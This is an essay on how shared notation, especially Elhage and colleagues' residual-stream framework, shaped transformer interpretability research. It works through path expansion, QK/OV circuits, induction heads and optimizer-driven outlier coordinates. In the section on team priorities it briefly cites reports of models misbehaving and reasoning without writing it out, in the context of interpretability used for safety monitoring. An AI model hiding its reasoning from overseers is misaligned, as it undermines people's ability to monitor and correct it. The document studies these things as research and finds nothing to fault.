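# How notation and shared formalisms shape interpretability research

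## Transformers, interpretability and what a notation does

Mechanistic interpretability researchers reverse-engineer trained neural networks, usually language models, by trying to work out from a model's internal numbers how it arrives at its outputs. To do this they need a notation for describing the model, and many of them now share one. Its best-known term is "residual stream", which refers to the long list of numbers a language model keeps for each word while it processes a text. Researchers often called this list an "embedding", but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) renamed it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* because they thought the old name misled people about what the numbers hold.

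Renaming a network's parts could matter because the words and symbols researchers learn could affect what they look for, even though the network gives the same outputs whatever its parts are called. Chris Olah, the last author on the 2021 paper, had believed this for years. In *Research Debt*, an essay on how badly researchers explain their work, Olah and Carter (2017) counted notation among "the user interfaces for ideas". They thought good notation helps people think clearly about an idea as well as learn it.

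### How a transformer works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text and predicts what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers of fixed length $d$. In the original transformer $d$ was 512, and in large models it can reach tens of thousands. This starting vector is the token's embedding in the narrow, undisputed sense of the word.

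The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which alternate between two types. An attention layer moves information between token positions. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; textbooks also say "feedforward layer") works on each position separately. Neither type replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result back in:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

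At any depth, the vector at a given position is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, a running total called the residual stream. Real models also rescale the vector before each layer, which these formulas leave out.

*Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a good example of why attention is necessary. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken, but if "wide" replaces "tired", "it" means the road. To interpret "it" correctly, a model has to bring information from one word's position to another's, and attention is the only part of a transformer that can do this.

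An attention layer contains several attention heads that run side by side (the original transformer had eight). At each position a head computes three short vectors, which researchers call the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, by multiplying matching entries and adding them up. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then mixes the value vectors $v_j$ in those proportions, and a final matrix $W_O$ stretches the mixture back to length $d$:

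$$\text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

An MLP layer is simpler to describe but has so far been harder to understand. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a list that is typically four times as long, whose entries are the layer's neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, such as setting negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to length $d$.

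After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model uses these to pick the next token.

### What interpretability researchers try to find out

Anyone with a copy of a model can print out all of these numbers. However, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the intermediate numbers, or activations, to neural activity in a brain, because they carry the model's processing but nobody can easily read them.

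*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes asking why a model made a particular decision from asking how it solves a whole class of problems. It treats the second question as the concern of mechanistic interpretability. One example it cites is a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock face. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Researchers hope to use such explanations to monitor models for dangerous behaviour, edit them, and predict what they will do in untested situations.

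Sharkey and colleagues describe the work as breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Notation matters most in the first step, when researchers decide what the parts are. The obvious candidates, single neurons and single attention heads, often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for "features", properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions in the space of activations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that people use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for the thing in the world that it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Asking which directions a model uses is a different project from asking what it represents, and using one word for both makes the two easy to confuse.

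### Notation, formalism and metaphor

A notation is a system of symbols, diagrams or names for writing something down. For example, the unembedding matrix is $W_U$ in the framework and $U$ in Jurafsky and Martin, but the meaning is the same. Small choices can still make a text harder to read. In their class notes, *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) warn that one survey of the field confuses mathematicians because it writes vectors as rows.

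A formalism is a notation together with rules for calculating or reasoning with it. The framework's main example is path expansion. Elhage and colleagues write a transformer as a product with one factor for each layer, then multiply the product out into a sum. The rule is the one from school algebra:

$$(1+a)(1+b) = 1 + a + b + ab$$

If $a$ and $b$ stand for two layers, $(1 + a)(1 + b)$ expands to $1 + a + b + ab$. The 1 is the route from input to output that skips both layers, $a$ and $b$ are the routes through one layer, and $ab$ is the route through both. A researcher can then ask how much each route contributes to the prediction. The expansion works for attention layers if one holds the attention weights fixed, but it fails at the nonlinear step inside an MLP layer.

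A metaphor can suggest questions, even though it can't be used for calculation as a formula can. Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a "communication channel" because it does no processing itself and the layers communicate through it. A channel has limited bandwidth, which raises the question of whether the stream fills up and some parts of the network clear it. Elhage and colleagues did report hints of neurons and heads that erase what earlier layers had written. The formula $x + \text{Attention}(x)$ permits the same question, but it seems unlikely that many people would have thought of it from the formula alone.

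Metaphors can also bring in assumptions. Sharkey and colleagues talk about carving a network "at its joints", and Williams and colleagues object that this presupposes a single natural way to cut. They think the assumption affects how people read results. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list, and it gives finer or coarser lists depending on how the experimenter sets it up. Researchers often treat this as a defect. It's only a defect if there was one correct list to find. (Williams and colleagues grant that some researchers already take a more relaxed view.)

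In practice the categories overlap. "Residual stream" is both a name and a metaphor, and the formalism relies on the running sum it names. Jurafsky and Martin explicitly call it a metaphor, and say that the older phrase "residual connections" was a different metaphor for the same thing. The network itself stays the same however it is described. Elhage and colleagues present their whole description as an equivalent rewriting of the usual one. It gives the same outputs but makes different steps easy or visible, while the usual description is much faster to run on a computer.

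### Three claims about what notation changes

The most direct claim is that a notation changes what researchers notice. The best evidence for it would be two equally skilled groups studying the same network in different notations, with one group finding something the other misses. The claim would look weak if people regularly found the same things without the notation, and there is already one case of this. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had already introduced the "logit lens", which applies the unembedding matrix to the vector partway through the network to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier work explored the same additive structure, and they don't claim novelty for their conceptual points in general. So nobody needed their framework to see that the vector is a running sum, though it may have helped with the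 next step, tracing each contribution to that sum back through the weights.

Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a description. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, criticizes researchers who hear that the stream is "linear" and conclude that adding a vector halfway through a network should have a predictable effect at the end. The effect may not be predictable, because every later layer responds nonlinearly to the altered vector. The note acknowledges that such additions often work in experiments anyway. If the mistake is common, it is decent evidence that a description can shape expectations, but the note gives no count of how often it occurs.

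Notation may also affect which questions look tractable. Elhage and colleagues studied models with only attention layers, which their algebra handles well, although MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. If the notation drew people towards attention, researchers who write MLP layers differently should have made more progress with them. Loftus and colleagues describe one such alternative, Mor Geva's work treating an MLP layer as a store of keys and values. But Elhage and colleagues say they left MLP layers out partly because they'd had much less success with them, so the difficulty may have shaped the notation rather than the reverse.

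Two interpretability teams have recently changed their priorities for reasons that seem unrelated to notation, which is some evidence against this claim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 framework, and colleagues at Google DeepMind, announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems the team could try to solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include real incidents of models misbehaving and the worry that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Notation could still influence which problems each team picks next, but it clearly isn't the only influence on their agendas.

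The remaining claim is that a shared notation can help people take part in the field or keep them out. Loftus and colleagues say it gave their class a "unified mental map" to use when reading other papers, but readers may also skip work that uses the wrong vocabulary. The claim would be supported if newcomers contributed sooner because they had learned the notation, or if good answers went unread because they were written in other terms. It would be weakened if membership in the field depended on friends, forums and employers, whatever vocabulary people used. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) give evidence for both sides in *Mechanistic?*. They describe two communities that study language models with similar methods, and they quote members of the older one complaining that the newer one keeps rediscovering its results. But they sort researchers into the two communities by social network and background,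 and they regard the split as mainly cultural.

### Why the effect of notation is hard to isolate

A successful notation usually has other advantages too. The 2021 framework had 25 authors at a well-resourced AI company. The paper came with videos and interactive diagrams, and it also announced the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. Olah already had a large audience; *Research Debt* put the average readership of one of his blog posts at over 100,000. Meanwhile, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount, charities gave out millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability, a training programme called MATS became a main way in for people from outside machine learning, and student societies discussed the subject over free pizza. Any of these could explain why people adopted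 the framework's vocabulary and then worked on the same problems as its authors.

Changes in notation can be hard to separate from changes in engineering, as two drafts of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook material on transformers show. *Transformers and Pretrained Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2023) explained the transformer with "residual connections", while the 2025 draft credits Elhage and colleagues with the residual stream and calls it "more perspicuous". The two drafts also describe different designs. In the 2023 version, the model rescales the running total itself after every layer, so no plain sum survives. The 2025 version follows what had become the more common design, in which the model rescales only the copy that enters each layer and leaves the total unchanged. The stream picture fits this newer design much better, so some of the change in wording may reflect the change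 in engineering. The 2025 draft also still uses the older term "embedding" for vectors in the middle of the network. Interpretability itself has since entered the curriculum, with a half-written chapter in the August 2026 release of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

No single kind of evidence solves the problem, but each has different weaknesses. The equations show which steps a notation shortens, and experiments on trained networks can test the expectations it encouraged. Comparing rival definitions of a "circuit" shows how much a finding depends on the wording. Studying courses and communities shows who learns a notation and from whom, while laboratory studies can assign notations to people at random. The history of physics and mathematics includes notations that outlived the people who first promoted them.

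## How the residual stream notation rewrote the transformer

Elhage and colleagues objected to the word "embedding" because it suggests a vector that describes one token. They believed that part of the vector's space is often reserved for information about other tokens, which attention heads copy in. Their table of symbols still gives both the old and new names for the vector. Most of the rest of the framework regroups the transformer's matrix multiplications to write the model as a sum, with a separate term for each path from input to output.

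### Attention heads as terms in a sum

In the 2017 description of the transformer, each head in an attention layer produces a short result vector. The layer joins these vectors end to end and multiplies the combined vector by a single matrix. This multiplication seems to blend the heads together, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributed.

In fact they stay separate. Suppose a layer has two heads whose results are single numbers, 3 and −1, and an output matrix with columns (1, 0) and (2, 1). Stacking the results and multiplying gives

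$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3-2\\0-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying each result by its own column and then adding gives

$$3\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+(-1)\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-2\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The answers agree because each column only ever multiplies one head's result. In a real model each result $r^h$ is a longer vector and each head has its own block of columns $W_O^h$, but the rule is the same:

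$$W_O\begin{pmatrix}r^1\\r^2\\\vdots\end{pmatrix}=\sum_h W_O^h\,r^h$$

The stacked version runs faster, but the sum makes it easier to study individual heads. In the example, it's easy to see from the sum that removing the second head would change the output from (1, −1) to (3, 0).

Other researchers had already used the sum for this purpose. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wrote attention this way and explained in a footnote that it was equivalent to stacking and made their exposition easier. They then multiplied each term by a switch equal to 1 or 0 and turned heads off one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder significantly changed translation quality when removed, and in half of those cases the translations improved. In the same month, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head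 Self-Attention*, reported that the most important heads in another translation model had consistent roles that often made linguistic sense. They could remove 38 of its 48 encoder heads with very little loss. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021) also combines heads by summation. Researchers can also switch off a head in the stacked version by setting its part of the long vector to zero, so the sum probably only made these experiments easier to describe.

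### Separating where a head attends from what it copies

Elhage and colleagues then regrouped the steps inside a single head. Its value vectors are $v_j = W_V x_j$, where $x_j$ is the stream's vector at position $j$. Putting this into the formula for the head's output gives

$$\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

$W_O$ and $W_V$ only ever appear as a product, which the framework calls $W_{OV}$. The same thing happens with queries and keys. The score that decides how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ is

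$$q_i\cdot k_j=(W_Q x_i)^\top(W_K x_j)=x_i^\top\,(W_Q^\top W_K)\,x_j$$

and the framework calls this product $W_{QK}$. So a head has four matrices, but what it does depends on only two products. $W_{QK}$ fixes where it attends and $W_{OV}$ fixes what it copies from there. Queries, keys and values, which textbooks present as the basic ingredients of attention, become intermediate steps that one can skip. Elhage and colleagues call the two products, once extended to run from tokens to tokens, the QK and OV circuits. This is a narrower sense of "circuit" than most researchers use.

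Running a model with the product $W_O W_V$ stored as a single matrix would be very inefficient. In a small model whose residual stream has 768 entries and whose heads each work with 64, storing $W_O$ and $W_V$ separately takes 98,304 numbers per head, while storing their product takes 589,824.

A head isn't simply a fixed matrix, because its attention weights depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues get around this by imagining that they run the model twice. They record all the attention weights on the first run and hold them at those values on the second. This makes every attention layer linear, so the scores for the next token become a linear function of the input tokens. However, the second run can't explain why the heads attended where they did.

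The additive stream also lets a researcher connect layers that are far apart. An earlier layer writes to the stream with its output weights, and a later layer reads from it with its input weights. Multiplying the two gives a "virtual weight", which describes how much the later layer picks up directly from the earlier one. In the two-head example, a later neuron that reads only the second entry of the vector has input weights (0, 1). Its virtual weight from the first head is $(0,1)\cdot(1,0)=0$, and from the second it is $(0,1)\cdot(2,1)=1$. The neuron receives −1, all of it from the second head. The virtual weights aren't stored in the model's files, and someone who saw only the combined vector (1, −1) couldn't tell which head the −1 came from.

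### Writing the model as a sum of paths

A transformer with no attention layers just looks up a token's embedding and unembeds it again, $W_U W_E$. It can only predict the next token from the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". Adding a layer of 12 heads gives

$$W_U\Big(1+\sum_{h=1}^{12}h\Big)W_E=W_U W_E+\sum_{h=1}^{12}W_U\,h\,W_E$$

where $h$ stands for everything a head does with its attention weights frozen, and 1 for the route that skips the layer. The old prediction from the current token is still there as the direct path, and each head adds a path of its own.

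With two layers, the expression in the middle becomes a product of two brackets, each with 13 terms. Multiplying them out gives 1 direct path, 24 paths through one head, and 144 paths through a head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call the two-head paths "virtual attention heads". A head that copies information from A to B, followed by one that copies it from B to C, acts like a single head with its own attention pattern. They suggest a model could use a virtual head to attend to the subject of the previous clause.

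*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) gives the general formula. A model with $L$ attention layers of $H$ heads has $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths that pass through exactly $l$ heads. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so the table below compares a 2-layer model with a 96-layer model, each with 12 heads per layer.

| Heads on the path | Paths in 2 layers | Paths in 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
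| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 1,152 |
| 2 | 144 | 656,640 |
| 3 | 0 | 246,896,640 |
| Any number | 169 | about $8.7\times10^{106}$ |

Nobody can list $10^{106}$ paths. One could examine the short ones and ignore the rest, but nearly all of the paths in the larger model pass through more than 80 heads, and a huge number of tiny contributions can still add up. Ignoring them needs some separate evidence that they don't matter. (This count also leaves out the MLP layers.)

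For the two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues measured whole classes of path without listing each path. They ran the model once and saved the attention weights. Then they ran it again with those weights fixed, saving each head's output but keeping it out of the stream, so only the direct path affected the prediction. In the next run they added the outputs saved from the previous one, which included the paths through one head, and they repeated this step to include the paths through two. The drop in prediction error from one run to the next showed how much each class contributed. The 144 two-head paths contributed little in this model. The direct path and the single heads, especially those in the second layer, accounted for most of what they needed to explain.

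The two layers interact more than the expansion of the output shows, because freezing the attention weights hides any effect the first layer has on where second-layer heads attend. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this and expand the attention scores separately. A second-layer head's query and key can each come from the direct route or from any of 12 first-layer heads, which adds 13 × 13 = 169 terms for each second-layer head. The most important interaction in the model was among these terms.

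### What the rewriting made findable

In a one-layer model, the expansion turns each head into two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the score for attending from one token to another, and the OV table shows how attending to a token changes the prediction. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has around 2.5 billion entries. Together, the tables show patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token make some next token more likely. For example, the tokenizer may store " Ralph" as one token when a space comes before it but split it into "R" and "alph" otherwise. Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph".

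The same algebra exposes a type of mistake. A head may learn that "keep … in" should lead to "mind" and "keep … at" should lead to "bay". Suppose it gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 whether the current token is "in" or "at", and attending to "keep" adds 4 to the scores of both "mind" and "bay". Then all four combinations get a boost of 2, including "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The head can't boost only the correct combinations, because the current token only affects how much the head attends to "keep", and the values in the OV table don't depend on the current token.

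This is probably the best example of the rewriting revealing something. Someone reading the model's predictions might notice that "keep in bay" was a little too likely, but would have no reason to expect the error or look for others like it. The separation into two tables predicts a family of such errors, and Elhage and colleagues found many of them. They admit that their examples are slightly cherry-picked, and they didn't measure how much the errors hurt the model's performance. Other heads or the direct path may cancel some of them out.

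Skip-trigrams also describe a one-layer model incompletely. Attention weights sum to one, so a head that attends more to one token must attend less to the others, and the effect of "keep" depends on what else is in the text. Elhage and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but readers who treat the tables as independent rules will get some predictions wrong.

Elhage and colleagues also used the OV tables to ask how many heads copy, meaning that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. The tables have billions of entries, too many to read, so they looked at each table's eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the combination raises the scores of the same combination. A random table should have about as many positive eigenvalues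 as negative ones, but in 10 of the 12 heads the eigenvalues were mostly positive.

The test isn't conclusive. Consider a made-up table for a vocabulary of two tokens:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&-4\\2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

A matrix can have eigenvalues of 1 and 3, both positive, and still have a −1 in the top-left corner, which means that attending to the first token makes that token less likely. Elhage and colleagues warn about cases like this and say they haven't found a fully satisfactory definition of copying. They also looked at how each token affects its own score and read some of the entries directly. These checks gave similar results, so the finding that most heads copy looks fairly solid, even if the exact count depends on the definition.

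Induction heads were the most important discovery in the two-layer model. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again. At "Dursley", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and adds a record of "Mr" to the vector there. A second-layer head computes its key at "Dursley" from that record. At the second "Mr", the second-layer head's query matches this key, so the head attends to "Dursley" and its OV circuit makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. The first head contributes only by changing the second head's keys, an effect the framework calls K-composition.

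To check this explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, so it could not rely on knowing which words usually go together. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The explanation also requires the QK circuit to match identical tokens and the OV circuit to copy them. Consistent with this, both circuits had strongly positive eigenvalues in every induction head. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this result was circular, since they had selected these heads for their strong K-composition. They argued that it was not, because a strong connection could just as well have been negative.

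Olah later reported that a software bug had affected the original diagram of which heads feed into which. The diagram had measured something narrower than intended, which responded very strongly to induction heads and filtered out other connections. The corrected diagram still shows the main link, so the basic mechanism survives. But two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, which makes the model less tidy than the paper made it look.

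Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a large database. How it works is no longer a mystery, but it contains far too much for anyone to hold in their head. *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website that carries their paper, has since published a more realistic example. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* takes a one-layer model that also has an MLP layer and writes out all its virtual weights, turning 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. Many of the largest weights turned out to be useless or harmful, so one can't understand the model just by reading off the largest ones.

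### What the framework set aside

The main omission is MLP layers, where the nonlinear function blocks path expansion. Suppose a neuron receives 3 along one path and −1 along another, and the function sets negative values to zero. The neuron outputs 2, the sum of its inputs, but applying the function to each path separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. There's no obvious way to divide the output of 2 between the paths.

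Elhage and colleagues show that the algebra can trace every contribution up to a neuron's input, and can trace the last MLP layer's neurons forward to the prediction. Joining the two halves requires knowing what each neuron represents, which they could rarely work out. They left MLP layers out partly for this reason and partly because attention heads on their own allow "an especially elegant treatment". That phrase is the closest they come to saying that the algebra guided their choice of models. In a February 2023 update, Olah called the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness.

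Elhage and colleagues regard their other omissions as superficial. Biases are constants that a layer adds to its output, and an extra stream entry that always equals 1 can reproduce them. The paper gives little attention to positional information because several competing methods exist and would have complicated the equations. Layer normalization, the rescaling before each layer, is harder to handle. It subtracts the vector's average, a fixed linear step that can be merged into the neighbouring weights, and then divides by a number that depends on how spread out the entries are. That number changes with the text. Paths that go through the same normalization all shrink or grow together, but paths through different layers become difficult to compare, which is a problem because the method is supposed to rank paths. Elhage and colleagues suggest avoiding this by training models with a different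 type of normalization.

### Whether the notation came first

The additive picture is older than the transformer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image-recognition networks in which each block adds its output to its input. They substituted the formula for each block into the next to get an "unraveled view", in which a network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths because each path either enters or skips each block. Deleting any one layer from an ordinary network reduced it to guessing, but deleting almost any single block from a residual network with 54 blocks made no noticeable difference. They thought the unraveled view helped explain this surprising result, since deleting a block leaves half of the paths intact. However, they list the deletion result among their reasons for starting the study, so they may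 have rewritten the formulas after finding it.

In 2016, NeurIPS reviewers of Veit and colleagues' paper raised two objections that also bear on the later framework. One pointed out that $(1+f_1)(1+f_2)$ expands into four terms only if the blocks are linear, and these weren't. Freezing the attention weights solves this for attention layers, so the expansion in Elhage and colleagues is exact where the earlier one was not. Another reviewer asked what anyone gains by multiplying out $(1+x_1)(1+x_2)\cdots(1+x_n)$, since the long version contains the same information as the short one. This objection applies equally to the 2021 framework. The only good answer is to point to things people found with the long version, and the "keep in bay" errors are a better answer than anything Veit and colleagues had. Later work has kept looking for ways to expand networks with nonlinear blocks, and *On residual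 network depth* (2025) traces this work back to the unraveled view.

Dong and colleagues came even closer to the framework, nine months before it appeared. They wrote attention as a sum over heads, multiplied the query and key matrices into one matrix that they also called $W_{QK}$, combined the value and output matrices, and expanded the whole network into paths. Elhage and colleagues credit them with deriving the same structure. But Dong and colleagues wanted to know why deep transformers work. They proved that attention layers alone, with no skip connections or MLP layers, make the vectors at all positions converge extremely quickly towards the same vector, and they argued that the short paths created by skip connections prevent this. They didn't look at what individual heads had learned. The two groups used nearly the same formalism in the same year to ask different questions, which suggests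 that their goals shaped what they studied more than the algebra did.

The logit lens is a more revealing comparison because its inventor ran into a puzzle that the framework later helped to solve. In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist used the lens on GPT-2 and found that the model's guesses usually improved gradually from layer to layer. The post explains this partly by noting that every connection in a transformer has the form $x+f(x)$. (The 2023 paper *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for some other models.) One test sentence repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word only appeared near the top of its guesses in the last few layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, who wrote that the model must recover the pattern "through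 some other computational route" but didn't identify it.

Induction heads are a plausible candidate for that route. The logit lens could show when the answer appeared but not where it came from, because it is applied to the running total rather than to the separate contributions. Elhage and colleagues draw a similar distinction. After renaming the residual stream, they decided that it wasn't the fundamental object to study, and multiplied out the weights that write to it. The comparison is only weak evidence that their notation led to the answer, because they also had much smaller models, a large team, and custom software that they call crucial to the analysis, while nostalgebraist was writing a blog post about a 48-layer model.

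Equations can show that two descriptions are equivalent and that one shortens a particular step, and publication dates can show that the framework didn't invent the additive picture. Neither can show what researchers would have done without the framework, or in what order they had their ideas before publishing. The author contributions statement in the 2021 paper helps a little with the order. It says that Elhage's evidence of neurons clearing information out of the stream informed the description of the stream as a communication channel. In that case a finding shaped the metaphor, though readers might assume the reverse because the paper presents the metaphor first. The statement also credits Olah with developing the framework's foundational ideas and discovering induction heads, but it doesn't say which came first.

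## Experiments testing what the notation led researchers to expect

The framework's algebra holds for any weights a transformer might have, but researchers also used the framework to guess what kind of weights training would produce. They expected that no single coordinate of the residual stream would stand out, and that each feature would have its own direction. Both expectations have turned out to be partly wrong in trained networks.

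### Why no coordinate of the stream should stand out

A stream vector is a list of $d$ numbers, each giving the vector's position along one axis. The choice of axes is arbitrary. In the earlier two-head example, the stream held (1, −1) and a neuron read it with weights (0, 1), so the neuron received −1. Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns the vector into about (1.41, 0) and the neuron's weights into about (−0.71, 0.71). The neuron still receives −1, even though the vector now has only one nonzero entry.

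To do this to a whole transformer, choose a rotation matrix $R$, for which $R^\top R = I$. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by $R^\top$ on its input side, and every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ on its output side. An MLP layer with nonlinear function $\sigma$ then computes

$$Rx + R\,W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}R^\top R\,x) = R\big(x + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)\big)$$

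The rotation cancels before it reaches $\sigma$, so every neuron gets the same input as before, and the new stream is the old one rotated. Attention heads also read the stream only through matrices, so the rotation cancels there too. The unembedding matrix then undoes the rotation, and the model makes the same predictions.

For this reason, researchers say that the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that no set of axes is special. The neurons inside an MLP layer do have one, because the function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately and rotating the neurons would change the result.

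Van Nierop showed in *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) that every layer has to use the same rotation, because each layer's output is added to its input. For the smallest GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 entries, van Nierop's formula still gives 293,761 independent ways to adjust the weights by rotation without changing any output.

Normalization restricts the argument a little. RMSNorm, the simpler method, divides the vector by a measure of its length, which a rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm also subtracts the average, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), but *SliceGPT* (2024) merges that step into the neighbouring weights. Both methods usually multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale. One can merge these scales into the weights too, but *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that, in general, only reordering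 the coordinates or flipping their signs still works if the scales stay in place.

*SliceGPT* uses these rotations to shrink models by deleting rows and columns of the weight matrices, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses them to run models with 4-bit numbers. So, as the algebra implies, a huge family of different weights computes the same function. Expecting the coordinates to look ordinary also requires assuming that training is equally likely to end up anywhere in that family.

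### The coordinates that stand out anyway

Tim Dettmers, who worked on running language models with low-precision numbers, found that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found the same pattern in a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream had 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of them reached values beyond 6 or −6, far outside the usual range. If features pointed in random directions, each would spread across all 1,280 coordinates and contribute about 1/36 of its size to any one.

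They measured the effect with kurtosis, which describes how much a list of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values:

$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\text{average of }(x_i-\bar x)^4}{\big(\text{average of }(x_i-\bar x)^2\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average of the list. A list of fifty 1s and fifty −1s has a kurtosis of 1. Changing a single 1 to 10 and a single −1 to −10 raises it to about 22.6, because the fourth power gives large values much more weight.

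Numbers drawn from a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. Activations in a stream without a privileged basis should also have a kurtosis of 3, because the entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like draws from a bell curve, and so does the sum of many such directions. The model's activations had a kurtosis far higher than 3. When Elhage, Lasenby and Olah randomly rotated the same vectors, the kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3, as expected if the original axes were responsible for the high value.

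They then looked for the cause by elimination. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike made no difference. Rotating a trained model barely changed its prediction error, which was evidence against the idea that a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates because computers lose precision when adding numbers of very different sizes.

The most informative test used two models trained with rotations built in. In the first, every layer read from and wrote to the stream through the same fixed random rotation. In the second, each read and each write had a different rotation. Both models learned as well as the original, and the stream's kurtosis was about 3 in both. In the first model, however, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for their own calculations. In the second, where the layers shared no coordinates,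 only small traces remained. This suggests that the layers build up the outliers together, in whatever coordinates they share.

That left Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training, as the most likely cause. Adam scales the change to each weight by the history of that weight's gradients. If the first gradient for two weights is (4, 1), plain gradient descent changes them in the ratio 4 to 1. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so both weights change equally, in the direction (1, 1). If one rotates the axes by 45 degrees, applies Adam and rotates back, the step is (1.41, 0) and only the first weight changes. Plain gradient descent would take the same step either way. So Adam depends on the choice of axes even though the transformer doesn't. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah attributed the effect to Adam only provisionally, because they had ruled out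 the alternatives they could think of but hadn't tested Adam itself.

### Testing the optimizer

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters using different optimizers. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 5.0 with gradient descent plus momentum (which also averages recent gradients) and 3.2 with plain gradient descent, though the gradient descent models needed eight times as much training. The paper also introduced OrthoAdam, a variant that works roughly like the example above. It rotates the gradient at random, applies Adam's calculation and rotates the result back. Kurtosis fell to 3.0 with almost no loss in prediction quality. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the high kurtosis, because OrthoAdam keeps nearly everything about Adam except its attachment to the model's own axes.

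All of these models also had a modified softmax, and it turned out to matter. Ordinary attention weights must sum to one, so a head that has nothing useful to attend to still has to attend to something. Heads often settle on the first token of the text, the only one that every position can see. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator so that a head can attend to nothing, where $s_{ij}$ is the attention score:

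$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1+\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Their longer training runs with 130-million-parameter models show what each change does. (Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.)

| Changes | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 514.9 | 141.5 | 22.9 |
| Softmax only | 175.4 | 144.2 | 22.7 |
| Optimizer only | 446.4 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
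| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 22.8 |

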